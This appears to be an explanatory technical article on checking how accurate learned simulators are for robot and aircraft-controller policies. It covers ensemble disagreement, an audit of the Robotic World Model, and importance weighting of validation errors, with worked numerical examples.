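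Distances between points also become more similar as the number of variables grows. If the variables are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the distance between two random points is about 52% of the average distance for two variables and about 11% for 45. The nearest neighbour is then not much closer than a typical point, and a kernel density estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth.

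Mahalanobis distance needs an estimate of every variance and correlation, or 1,035 numbers for 45 variables. With 45 data points or fewer, the matrix of these numbers has no inverse and the distance is undefined. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by vision and language models, first compresses each data point to 64 numbers that keep 95% of the variance, then adjusts the matrix so that it has an inverse. Such compression can remove a variable that hardly changes in the data but strongly affects the simulator's error. For example, it could remove sideslip, the angle at which air meets an aircraft from the side, because sideslip is small in ordinary flight.

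The average state may also be one that never occurs. With 45 variables, states from the data typically have a Mahalanobis distance of about √45, or 6.7, and hardly any have a distance close to zero. A trotting robot's joint velocities average about zero, so a robot standing still could look more familiar than almost any state in a recording that contains only trotting.

### The Robotic World Model and its penalty

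ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes training walking policies for it without a physics simulator. The policies train instead in the Robotic World Model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the robot's next state. The network takes the last 32 states and joint commands, at 50 per second, and its predictions are fed back in to simulate longer runs. Each simulated run used to train the policy lasts 100 steps, or two seconds.

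To keep the policy away from poorly predicted states, Li and colleagues gave the network five output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. They subtract the disagreement between the heads from the reward:

penalised reward = reward − λ × disagreement

The weight λ had a large effect, and the best results came with λ = 1. At 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator but failed outside it, often colliding or not walking at all. At 2 or more, they mostly stood still or made small movements.

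Li and colleagues also trained a policy on data from the real robot and ran it on the robot. They collected about an hour of recordings, all from a competent controller that never fell. They say the simulator worked well largely because the penalty discouraged the policy from leaving a narrow range of states, so the simulator had to be accurate only there. The penalty therefore reduces the mismatch between d and v during training instead of measuring it afterwards. They acknowledge that the penalty's weight may need tuning for each task and that the policy cannot explore beyond the recorded data.

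### Disagreement ranks the errors but understates them

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested whether this disagreement matches the learned simulator's actual error. Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, worked from the code, the trained network and the one recording that Li and colleagues had released. He rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs and training gradients matched those of the released code exactly.

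Over simulated runs of 100 steps, disagreement and error had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90. This measure is 1 when ranking the cases by either quantity gives the same order, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Part of the correlation arises because errors grow during a run, so anything else that grows during the run will correlate with them. In a later preprint, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh reports a correlation of 0.42 after holding both the run and the step number fixed.

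The disagreement was much too small. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation (one sigma) of the prediction. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. Singh calculated how much larger the disagreement would have to be to reach 68%.

| Steps ahead | Necessary multiplier |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 368 | 42 |

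No single λ can correct the error in scale, because the error grows from a factor of 6.6 to a factor of 31 within the 100 steps used for training. If the factor were constant, engineers could compensate with a larger λ.

Singh gives several reasons for the shortfall. Each of the five heads shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which keeps their simulated runs from drifting apart. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised the figure from 4.6% to 33%. Even one step ahead, before any drift, the figure was only 16%. Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the models share because of how they were built.

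Multiplying the disagreement by a separate factor at each horizon partly corrected its calibration. Singh fitted the factors on nine of the recording's ten episodes and tested them on the tenth. The share of outcomes within one sigma was within ten percentage points of the expected 68% at every horizon. At 100 steps, however, only 84% of outcomes were within two sigma instead of the expected 95%, because very large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. Results were mixed when the models were rebuilt and tested on episodes they had never seen.

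Nobody outside the original project knows which data the released network was trained on, and that data may include the ten episodes in these tests. The 0.90 and 4.6% may therefore not hold for new data.

Each head also predicts its own standard deviation σ, which is meant to describe randomness in the robot's motion. Li and colleagues took its low values as a sign that there was little randomness. Singh shows that the training method would make it small anyway. The code draws a random prediction μ + σε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 1, and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. The expected penalty is

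(μ − y)² + σ²

This is always smallest at σ = 0, however random the robot is. On artificial data with known noise, the predicted σ was 22 times too small. σ is therefore not a reliable measure of noise, but the reward penalty does not use it.

### Policies that left the recorded data

The released recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated motion. The robot trots throughout and never falls. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* examines what happens when policies train in simulators fitted to such data. Singh tested the policies in a physics model of the robot, which he built by hand in MuJoCo, a general-purpose physics engine. As a check, he used this model to run a policy released by Li and colleagues, and the robot fell in one of 80 episodes.

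In a pilot study, Singh trained one policy in the released network and three in networks he had trained on the recording. He measured how far each policy's simulated states and commands were from the data, then compared that distance with the released policy's.

| Where the policy trained | Average total reward in the learned simulator | Falls in the physics model | Distance from data, relative to the released policy |
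| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released network | 2.07 | 10% of episodes | 1.9 times |
| Three rebuilt networks | 3.79 to 5.13 | Every episode | 6.6 to 7.9 times |

The policies that failed had the highest simulated rewards, which fits the earlier account of training as a search for favourable errors. Singh gives the ratios but not the formula for the distance. The comparison is also confounded because the rebuilt networks had a single head, and so no disagreement penalty, while the released network had multiple heads and the penalty. When Singh rebuilt the network with five heads, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

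The recording also covered a narrow range of tasks. During training, the policies received random velocity commands, which set the walking speed and turning rate. Only 12.8% of these were close to one of the 21 commands in the recording. The audit found that the three rebuilt simulators almost never predicted a fall. Their policies fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true states leading up to a fall, they predicted it in at most 12% of cases.

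A network cannot learn what a fall looks like from a recording without falls, but this may not be the whole explanation. The released network also missed all eight falls it was tested on, yet its policy still walked in most episodes. The network's training data are unknown but were probably much broader than the recording.

These results come from a preprint by one researcher, and no independent group has reproduced them. Singh fitted the physics model to the same recording and did not test on a real robot. When he replayed recorded commands in the physics model, it predicted the motion well for about half a second, but by two seconds it was less accurate than assuming the robot had not moved. The policies also had little training. In a later test, two policies from the released network fell in 31% and 35% of episodes.

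### More data and smaller errors did not produce walking

If narrow data caused the failures, broader data should reduce them. Singh's audit describes four new simulators trained on data from the physics model. Two used 6 million transitions, of which 55% came from the released policy, 25% from other policies, and the rest from noisy or random motion. The other two used 10,000 of these transitions.

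Singh trained policies in one simulator of each kind, and none of them walked. In the 6-million simulator, the heads' predictions differed so much that the penalty outweighed the reward for walking. The policy learned to end each simulated episode as soon as possible, and the average episode shrank from 228 steps to one.

But this was not a fair test of broad data, because of two mistakes Singh found in his own design. He scaled the 45 state variables differently from Li and colleagues, which gave some, such as body tilt, far less weight in training. He also stopped training after about a tenth of one pass through the 6 million transitions, leaving most of them unused. He trained the second 6-million simulator for twice as long but did not train a policy in it.

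He then fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network, which already produced walking policies, on data from the physics model. He trained two or three policies in each copy and gave every policy a walking score from 0 to 1, based on how well it followed its velocity commands. The released policy scores 0.942 and standing still scores 0.069. He counted a copy as failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

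| Learning rate | Fine-tuning updates | Copies that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Original | 20 or 80 | 0 of 8 |
| One tenth of original | 80 | 2 of 2 |
| One tenth of original | 160 or 320 | 0 of 4 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics model more accurately than the released network did, both one and eight steps ahead, but only two did so at 100 steps. Thirteen of the copies failed, including the three with the lowest one-step error and the three with the lowest eight-step error. Broader data did not help here either. The only copy that failed after five updates had used a mixture of walking and other motion.

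Singh measured these errors while the released policy walked, so the audit does not show whether fine-tuning made the predictions worse in other states that a new policy visits during training. Disagreement between the heads also rose in nearly all the copies, which would have increased the penalty for walking even if the predictions were good. The planned statistical tests of whether error predicts walking were inconclusive.

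### The walk test

The walk test checks how a simulator responds when a policy reacts to its predictions, which the simulator's error on recorded commands does not show. Singh ran the released policy inside each learned simulator and compared how well it followed its velocity commands there and in the physics model. The policy never fell inside the released network, but it fell in 39% of episodes inside the 6-million simulator with longer training, even though that simulator was more accurate at 1, 8 and 100 steps.

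Across the released network and its 18 fine-tuned copies, the walk test best ranked the simulators by how well newly trained policies walked. Its command-following score had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the walking scores. Disagreement between the heads during the same test had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.84, with less disagreement corresponding to better walking. Eight-step error ranked the simulators partly in reverse.

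These were secondary results, and all 19 simulators came from the same network. According to the audit, the test may measure only how far fine-tuning moved a copy from the original. More fine-tuning could both raise disagreement and make new policies worse, without one causing the other. The test scores for following commands also differed by only a few percentage points.

The walk test also requires a policy that already works. The flight controller's engineers could run an existing autopilot in their simulator and compare the result with its recorded flights. This could reveal whether the simulator drifts or becomes unstable under feedback. But if the autopilot always stays well away from the stall, they would learn little about the region where the new controller spends 40% of its time.

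### Novelty and measured error in other simulators

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), Vakalis compared novelty scores with the prediction errors of learned simulators of Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The first score was the disagreement between five simulators of the same type. When a policy trained for the task chose the actions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error. With random actions, the correlation was only 0.027, even though these actions took the robot further from the training data, where engineers would most want a warning.

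Vakalis also tested a measure of distance from the training data, related to Mahalanobis distance, on two other types of simulator.

| Simulator type | Distance from data | Disagreement | Equal mix of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.521 | 0.776 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.140 | 0.417 | 0.388 |

The numbers are rank correlations with prediction error. Distance was informative for one type but only weakly informative for the other. Adding distance to disagreement slightly improved the ranking for the original five simulators, but the same formula slightly worsened it for both of these types. Vakalis recommends retesting any such combination before using it with a new type of simulator. The evidence covers one task, and "error" means the difference from a physics simulator, since no real robot was involved.

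A simulated run can also return to familiar states when the real system would not. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using a type of learned simulator that works from camera images. They started 50-step runs from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. Disagreement started high but soon fell to normal levels, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. The simulator had moved the run towards states like those in its training data. It also predicted rewards that were too high. In a simulator that worked directly from body measurements, as the Robotic World Model does, an unfamiliar start instead led to unstable predictions and high disagreement.

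The flight controller could have the same problem if the simulator modeled a stall recovery incorrectly, because novelty would be low again in level flight. Engineers could reduce this risk by treating the rest of a run as unvalidated once any state exceeds the novelty threshold.

Other unfamiliar states are simulated well. If every validation flight headed north, a flight to the south would be unlike the data, but the simulator's aerodynamic errors would be the same. Learned simulators can also generalise to some extent. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) argues that a well-trained one can be reliable for moderately unfamiliar actions. It supports this indirectly, by showing that policies did better with a fully trained simulator than with versions saved early in training.

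Novelty does not measure danger either. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.108 between disagreement and how close a simulated robot was to an obstacle, over about 50,000 states. Disagreement was highest in open areas far from obstacles.

A familiar state can also have a large error that engineers have already measured. States close to the flight controller's ten near-stall points could have low novelty scores, but the simulator's average error at those points is six times its error in level flight.

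## Reweighting validation errors to match the policy's states

Novelty scores and coverage counts describe where the validation data lie, but not the errors measured there. Importance weighting uses the errors from the existing validation data and gives each one more or less weight depending on how much time the policy spends in states similar to the state where it was measured.

The importance weight of a state and action is the policy's visit share divided by the validation share:

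w(s,a) = d(s,a) / v(s,a)

Multiplying and dividing by v leaves the average under d unchanged, so

average under d = sum of d × e = sum of v × (d/v) × e = average under v of w × e

This holds if v is positive wherever d is. The estimate is the average of w × e over the n validation points. Shimodaira (2000) used such weights to fit statistical models under covariate shift.

For the flight controller, the calculation looks like this.

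| Flight region | Validation points | Weight w | Average error e | Contribution v × w × e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level flight | 140 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Turns | 50 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Near stall | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2.4 |

The contributions add up to 3.2, more than twice the plain average of 1.5. Post-stall flight has no weight, because its validation share is zero, so the 3.2 covers only 90% of the policy's time. Dividing by 0.9 gives 3.6, the average error over the time the policy spends in the three regions with data.

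### How many measurements the result depends on

The ten near-stall points contribute three quarters of the 3.2. Increasing the error at one of them by 1 would raise the total by 8/200 = 0.04, while the same increase at a level-flight point would raise it by 0.0014.

The effective sample size summarises this imbalance:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

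In *P3O*, a paper on training policies partly with old data, Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola (2019) use this formula divided by the number of points, and credit the idea to Kong (1992). The flight controller's weights add up to 180 and their squares to about 723, so the effective sample size is 180²/723, or about 45. The weighted average of the 200 measurements is therefore about as precise as a plain average of 45 measurements from the states the policy visits.

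This rule of thumb assumes that the errors vary equally in every region. Suppose instead that their standard deviation is 0.5 in level flight, 1 in turns and 3 near the stall. The standard error of the estimate of 3.2 is then 0.38, nearly all of it from the ten near-stall points. A thousand more measurements in level flight would leave it at 0.38, while ten more near the stall would reduce it to 0.27.

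The effective sample size also does not depend on how much time the policy spends in states with no validation data. If the controller spent half its time past the stall and divided the rest among the other regions in the same proportions as before, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the effective sample size would still be 45.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, connect the precision of the weighted average to how different the two distributions are. For errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a weighted average of R, the variance has an upper limit:

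variance of w × e ≤ (average under v of w²) − R²

The first term on the right equals the sum of d²/v. Its logarithm is a Rényi divergence, a measure of how far d departs from v. For the three regions with data, the first term is about 3.6. If no error can exceed 10, R is 0.32, and the standard error of the 3.2 estimate is at most about 1.3, assuming independent measurements.

Cortes and colleagues prove guarantees for unbounded weights as long as the average of w² is finite. That average can be infinite even if every weight is finite. For example, suppose the angles of attack in the validation data and those the policy visits follow bell curves with the same centre, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 degrees respectively. Far from the centre, the weight grows so fast that the average of w² is infinite. It would be finite if the validation data had a standard deviation above 3/√2, or about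 2.1 degrees.

An engineer with a few hundred points could easily miss this problem. The points with enormous weights are so rare that the sample probably contains none of them, so the effective sample size calculated from it could look good.

### Clipping the weights

Engineers can stop a few points from dominating by clipping the weights, which means replacing every weight above a limit c with c. They can also flatten the weights by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows both methods for the flight controller. Its last column divides by the sum of the weights instead of by 200.

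| Weights | Near-stall weight | Effective sample size | Weighted sum / 200 | Weighted sum / total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights | 8 | 45 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Clipped at 4 | 4 | 81 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Clipped at 2 | 2 | 117 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Square roots | 2.8 | 138 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| No weighting | 1 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Clipping makes the estimate steadier but biases it. Error sizes are never negative, so clipping can only lower the sum in the fourth column. With a limit of 2, this sum is below the plain average, although states near the stall make up a much larger share of the controller's time than of the validation data. Dividing by the total weight partly corrects this, but the result still moves towards the plain average, which the engineers wanted to correct.

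If the engineers report how much of the policy's time they have clipped away, readers can bound the error this causes. With weights clipped at 4, the near-stall region counts for 0.05 × 4 = 20% of the time instead of 40%. If errors there cannot exceed 10, omitting the other 20% lowers the weighted sum by at most 0.20 × 10 = 2.0, and in this example it lowers it by 1.2.

In training, some bias can be acceptable if it makes learning more stable. Fakoor and colleagues note that a low limit on the ratios makes old data less useful, while a high one makes the updates noisier. They also found it hard to choose a fixed limit. When they tested an earlier algorithm on five Atari games with its published limit of 10, the part of its update that applies only when a ratio exceeds the limit stayed at zero throughout training.

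*P3O* instead sets the limit to the effective sample size divided by the number of points, and adds a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. This limit can work for training steps but be useless for validation. For the flight controller, it would be 0.22, below even the level-flight weight of 0.29, so every point would have the same weight, and dividing by the total weight would give the plain average.

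### The error must be the same in both samples

The derivation uses the same error e(s,a) for the validation flights and the policy's flights. Weighting changes how much each state counts but not the error measured there. For correcting a biased sample, Mohri's lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning* likewise require the function that gives the right answer for each input to be the same for the training data and the later data.

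This condition can fail when a variable such as pitch rate is not recorded. Suppose the test pilots approached the stall slowly, while the controller pitches up fast. If the error during fast approaches is 12 instead of 6, the true contribution of the three regions is 5.6, but the weighted estimate is still 3.2.

Engineers can partly check whether the recorded variables determine the error by comparing validation flights by a test pilot with those by an older autopilot. If the two show clearly different errors in the same region, the recorded variables do not determine the error, and weights based on them will not correct for the difference. Similar errors are weaker evidence that the variables do determine it, because the new controller may do something that neither the pilot nor the older autopilot did.

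Broad regions cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of a near-stall region split at 10 degrees, the average error was 3 in the lower half and 9 in the upper half. Suppose the policy spends 5% of its time in the lower half and 35% in the upper half. Splitting the region changes the weights from 8 for both halves to 2 for the lower and 14 for the upper. This raises the total reweighted error from 3.2 to 4.1, but reduces the effective sample size from 45 to 30.

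### Estimating the weights from two samples

The engineers can calculate the weights for four regions by counting. If the states had dozens of continuous variables, the engineers could estimate the two densities and divide one by the other, but the densities are hard to estimate and the division magnifies the errors wherever v is small. Several methods skip the separate density estimates and estimate the ratio directly from a sample of validation points and a sample of the policy's states.

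One method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. *DDPG++* (2020), by Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola, describes the steps for logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Draw equally many points from each sample and label them by their source.
2. Fit the classifier to the combined points.
3. At each validation point, divide the predicted probability that the point came from the policy by the probability that it came from the validation data.

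This quotient estimates w. For example, ten of 200 validation points are near the stall, and about 80 of 200 policy states would be. A classifier whose only input is the region would give a near-stall point a probability of 80/90 of coming from the policy, so the quotient is 8. If the samples differ in size, the engineers also have to multiply the quotient by the number of validation points and divide by the number of policy states. With 10,000 simulated states, about 4,000 are near the stall, so the quotient is 400, and multiplying it by 200/10,000 gives 8 again.

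If the two samples come from the same distribution, even the best classifier is right only half the time, and all the weights are close to 1. A classifier that is nearly always right signals a problem for reweighting, because the two samples barely overlap. Fakoor and colleagues found small ratios throughout training on a simulated humanoid robot with 376 state variables. They took this as a sign that most actions in the old data were very different from those the current controller would choose.

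Another method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), models the unknown ratio as a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on some of the policy's states. It sets their heights to maximize the average logarithm of the estimated ratio over the policy's states. The heights cannot be negative, and the estimated ratio must average 1 over the validation points. Without the second condition, scaling up all the heights would increase the average logarithm without limit.

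Least-squares fitting minimises the squared difference between the estimated ratio u and the true ratio w, averaged under v. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square solves the problem:

½ × average under v of (u − w)² = ½ × average under v of u² − average under d of u + a constant

The middle term follows from v × w = d. Engineers can calculate both averages on the right from their samples and ignore the constant because it does not depend on u. For separate regions, the minimum is at u = d/v, the ratio of the counted shares.

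In practice, the fit includes a penalty on large values of u to reduce noise. If the penalty is ½ × λ × u² for each region, the solution becomes d/(v + λ). With λ = 0.01, the near-stall weight falls from 8 to 6.7, while the level-flight weight hardly changes. The penalty therefore has a similar effect to clipping and the same drawback.

The choice of model matters for all three methods. Logistic regression on the raw variables can only produce a ratio whose logarithm is linear in them. If a policy concentrates on medium speeds and the validation data contain many slow and fast flights, the ratio peaks at medium speeds, and a linear function cannot represent that peak. The engineers would have to add a squared term or use a more flexible classifier.

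### A factory simulator calibrated with weights

Kisamori, Kanagawa and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulator Calibration under Covariate Shift with Kernels*, used importance weights to calibrate simulators, which means choosing a simulator's adjustable parameters so that its outputs match real data. They choose parameters θ that make the weighted squared error small:

(1/n) × sum over i of w(xᵢ) × (yᵢ − r(xᵢ,θ))²

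Here yᵢ is the real output for input xᵢ, and r(xᵢ,θ) is the simulator's output.

The weights matter when no setting of the parameters reproduces the real system everywhere, which is the usual situation for a simulator. The fit then has to be less accurate for some inputs, and the weights determine which ones. If one setting did reproduce the system exactly, the weights would make little difference, because with enough data both the weighted and the unweighted fit would find it.

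A synthetic test, based on one of Shimodaira's, makes this compromise easy to calculate. The real system follows the curve y = x³ − x plus noise, and the simulator can produce only straight lines. The training inputs have mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, and the later inputs have mean 0 and variance 0.3. The best line has a slope of 1.25 for the training inputs and −0.1 for the later inputs. An unweighted fit would give the steeper line however much data it had. The weights in this test never exceed about 2.4, and 100 weighted training points have an effective sample size of about 64, so weighting loses little precision.

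Many simulators give no formula for how their output changes with each parameter, and each run can be slow. Kisamori and colleagues' method therefore needs only ordinary simulator runs:

1. Draw a few hundred parameter settings at random from a plausible range.
2. Run the simulator with each setting on all the training inputs.
3. Compare each set of outputs with the real outputs, using the weighted squared error.
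4. Combine the comparisons into an estimate of which parameter values are plausible, and generate a set of representative settings from it.
5. Run the simulator with these settings on new inputs and average the predictions.

In the synthetic test, this method predicted better than the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to search for plausible parameters, when both were limited to a few simulator runs. Both methods used the weights, so the comparison shows how efficiently they use simulator runs, not whether weighting helps.

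The main application was a simulated factory that assembles and inspects products. The input x is the number of products ordered for one day, and the output is the time needed to make them. The simulator's four parameters are the mean and variance of the processing time at the assembly machine and at the inspection machine. Orders are around 100 products in trial production and around 120 in mass production. At 110 products or more, the workers and machines are overloaded, so the mean assembly time rises from 2 to 3.5 and the mean inspection time from 5 to 7. However, the simulator must use the same parameter values for all order sizes.

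There were 50 training points. Kisamori and colleagues call the spread of 10 in each set of orders a variance, but with that variance almost no training order would exceed 110, and their data include such orders. If 10 is the standard deviation, about eight of the 50 training orders would be above 110, and the weight is

w(x) = exp((x − 110)/5)

The weight is 0.14 for an order of 100 and 7.4 for an order of 120. Its logarithm is linear in x, so logistic regression could estimate it well. The estimated parameters were close to the true values for small orders without weights, and close to the true values for large orders with them.

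The factory example also illustrates the condition on the error. The time per product changes at an order size of 110, but this change is part of the relation between order size and time, which is the same in trial and mass production. An order of 115 takes equally long in both. If the factory hired more workers before mass production began, the relation would change, and weighting the trial data would give the wrong answer.

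A second experiment used a more detailed simulator of a factory that turns metal pipes into valves. It has 12 parameters, two for the breakdowns and repairs in each of six processes. Only the mean time between failures at inspection changes for large orders, falling from 70 to 50 at 140 products. The unweighted method estimated this time as 70.9, and the weighted method estimated it as 54.5. On test inputs from the large orders, the root-mean-square prediction error was 1,640 without weights and 148 with them.

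Kisamori and colleagues obtained this elevenfold improvement under favourable conditions. They generated the "real" data with the simulator itself, switching its parameters at the threshold, so one setting was exactly right for all large orders. This would not be true of a real factory. They also assumed that the weights were known or already estimated, and the training data included some large orders.

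If the flight controller's engineers used weights to calibrate their simulator, they would mostly be fitting it to the ten near-stall points, and they could no longer use those points for validation.

### From whole flights to single states

Engineers can also calculate a policy's weights from action probabilities. Suppose they have recordings of an older controller that chose its actions partly at random. At each step, they divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that the old controller chose it. They then multiply these ratios over a whole flight to get the flight's weight. The probabilities of the aircraft's responses cancel because the same aircraft would respond in the same way to the same actions.

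Such products become useless over long flights. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, give an example with states arranged in a circle. The old policy moves clockwise with some probability, and the new policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 0.6, each clockwise step in the recording multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and each anticlockwise step multiplies it by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The average squared weight grows by a factor of

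0.4²/0.6 + 0.6²/0.4 = 1.17

per step. After 100 steps it is about 5 million, so roughly 5 million recorded runs would be as informative as a single run of the new policy.

Yet both policies spend the same share of time in every state of the circle. They differ only in their actions, so a weight for a single state and action needs only one ratio:

w(s,a) = (new policy's visit share of s / old policy's visit share of s) × (new policy's probability of a / old policy's probability of a)

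In the circle, the first factor is 1 everywhere, and the average squared weight stays at 1.17 regardless of run length. If the steps are treated as independent, each recorded step is then worth about 86% of a step taken by the new policy.

The difficulty is to find the first factor without flying the new policy. Liu and colleagues use the fact that visits have to balance. Write u(s) for this factor and b for the ratio of action probabilities at one step. Over a long run, for every state s′,

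u(s′) = average of u(s) × b over the recorded steps that arrive at s′

The right-hand side is how often the new policy would enter s′, relative to how often the recorded policy did. If u satisfies this equation at every state, it is the true ratio, up to a constant factor. With a discount factor, the equation also needs a term for where the runs start.

In a continuous system, hardly any two recorded steps arrive at exactly the same state, so engineers cannot calculate this average one state at a time. Liu and colleagues instead pair the candidate for u with a second function that assigns a number to each arrival state. They choose the second function to make the overall imbalance as large as possible, and train the candidate until this largest imbalance is small.

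The method was developed to estimate a new policy's reward from old recordings, but engineers could replace the reward with the simulator's error. They could then estimate the simulator's average error over the states the new policy would visit on the real system, before flying it. Unlike the visit shares in the flight controller's table, these weights would come from real flights.

However, the proof requires that the old policy visits every state, and the engineers have to know how likely the old controller was to choose each action. An ordinary autopilot always gives the same command in the same state, so any other command the new policy gives would have no weight. The probabilities of a test pilot's actions are unknown.

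Liu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, a pendulum and traffic lights in a traffic simulator. In the taxi task, it was almost as accurate as running the new policy directly. As the runs grew longer, their method became more accurate, while methods that multiply ratios became less accurate. But the policies they compared were similar. In the taxi task, the new policy came from 1,000 rounds of training, and the old data came from a mixture of that policy and the version after 950 rounds. A test pilot and a learned controller could differ much more than these policies did.

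Researchers also multiply ratios to correct simulated runs instead of recorded ones. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Haghgoo and colleagues that divides the real probability of each transition by its simulated probability. A classifier estimates these ratios from real and simulated transitions. To limit the variance of the products, the method also gives more weight to runs with high rewards when training the simulator.

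### Fitting a simulator to the policy's states

If engineers can still change the simulator, they can use the weights to make it more accurate in the states the policy visits. *Weighted model estimation for offline model-based reinforcement learning* (Hishinuma and Senda, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of weight. The natural weight uses the states the policy visits in the real system, and the artificial weight uses the states it visits in the simulator. The artificial weight is easier to estimate because it needs only simulated runs and a classifier.

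They justify the artificial weight with the form of the simulation lemma that averages over simulated visits. Their bound is

|V in the world − V in the simulator| ≤ √2 × γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × √(average under v of w × c − h)

Here c is the simulator's expected log loss, which is high when the simulator gives a low probability to what really happens next. The constant h is the smallest entropy, or randomness, of any real transition. Reducing the weighted loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the gap in total reward. The factor of 1/(1 − γ)² makes this bound as loose as the earlier ones.

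Changing the simulator also changes which states the policy visits in it, so the method repeatedly runs the policy in the current simulator, estimates the weights, and refits the simulator with them. A full version also accounts for how each change in the simulator's parameters affects which states the policy visits. The full version is too slow for large neural networks, so Hishinuma and Senda also give a simpler version that omits that calculation but is not guaranteed to converge.

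The first test of the method used a pendulum that a controller swings upright from a hanging position. The recordings came from random actions, and the simulator was a neural network too small to fit all of them well. The controller's real score was −15.7. The simulator predicted −80.7 after ordinary fitting and −17.8 after weighted fitting. After ordinary fitting, it wrongly predicted that the controller would fail to swing the pendulum up, because ordinary fitting had used the network's limited capacity on states that the controller rarely visits.

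The results on larger simulated robots were less clear. To keep the fit stable, Hishinuma and Senda raised the weights to the power 0.2, which brings them much closer to 1. The near-stall weight of 8, for example, would become 1.5. The average score was higher with weighting in eight of 12 datasets and lower in four, but most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Of the two largest differences, one was in favor of weighting and the other was against it.

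| Recordings of a two-legged robot | Score without weights | Score with weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a medium and an expert policy | 59.5 | 108.2 |
| From a medium policy only | 81.7 | 60.7 |

In the first case, the robot fell in two of five runs without weights and in none with them. In the second, these results were reversed. Hishinuma and Senda claim an improvement in only the first case. They suggest that the simulator had to interpolate between recorded states for the pendulum, but extrapolate beyond them for the robots. They think weighting can help with states slightly outside the data, but that states far outside it need something else, such as built-in knowledge of the system's structure.

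*Minimax Model Learning* (2021), by Voloshin, Jiang and Yue, avoids choosing a single set of weights. It also changes what counts as an error. A simulator can predict the next state wrongly without affecting the policy's expected reward, so the method compares the values of the next states:

L(w,V) = average under v of w(s,a) × (expected V of the simulated next state − V of the real next state)

The method considers a whole set of candidate weights and a set of candidate value functions, and looks for the simulator with the smallest worst-case L. Its main result follows from the same step-by-step exchange as the simulation lemma:

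|V in the world − V in the simulator| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × largest |L(w,V)| over the candidates

The bound is guaranteed only if the candidates include the true weight, based on real visits, and the policy's true value function in the simulator. For that pair, γ/(1 − γ) × |L| equals the gap, so using the largest |L| cannot underestimate it. The engineers do not have to know which candidates are right, but a larger set makes the bound looser.

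They could use the same idea to report a range for a finished simulator. If the flight controller's real share of time near the stall could be between 0.30 and 0.50, the near-stall weight would be between 6 and 10. With the other two weights fixed, the three regions would contribute between 2.6 and 3.8. This range accounts for uncertainty about how much time the controller spends near the stall, but not for noise in the ten measurements.

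Later methods mostly differ in how they obtain the weights. According to Wei and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on all past data had larger errors on data from the most recent policies than on the data overall. Their method gave more weight to recordings from policies similar to the current one. Ma and colleagues estimated a ratio of visit shares. Their method learned from less data and reached higher scores on simulated robots. Yang and colleagues worked with fixed recordings and found that their results depended heavily on including the weights when fitting the model.

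These studies are evidence that weighting can help train better policies in simulated benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that a weighted validation score is accurate, because a policy can earn a higher reward in a simulator whose average error is still unknown. Engineers could test the score by calculating it from old flights, flying the new policy where it is safe, and comparing the score with the errors they then measure.

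## When the policy visits states with no validation data

Importance weighting needs measurements in every region the policy visits. The flight controller spends 10% of its simulated time past the stall, where the engineers have none. The weighted total of 3.2 leaves out that tenth, so the full average is

average error = 3.2 + 0.1 × (average post-stall error)

The validation data contain no information about the last term, and no choice of weights can change that.

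### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose there are two worlds, A and B. The real aircraft behaves the same in both during level flight, in turns and near the stall. Past the stall, the simulator's error is 0 in A and 50 in B. All 200 validation points come from regions where the aircraft behaves the same in both worlds, so the same test flights would produce the same measurements. The policy's simulated flights are also the same, because the engineers use the same simulator in both.

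An estimator is a rule for turning these data into a number, so it gives the same number in both worlds. But the correct answer is 3.2 in world A and 3.2 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.2 in world B. An estimate of 5.7 is wrong by 2.5 in either world, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 2.5 in one of them. In general, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than

½ × (policy's share of time without data) × (range of possible errors there)

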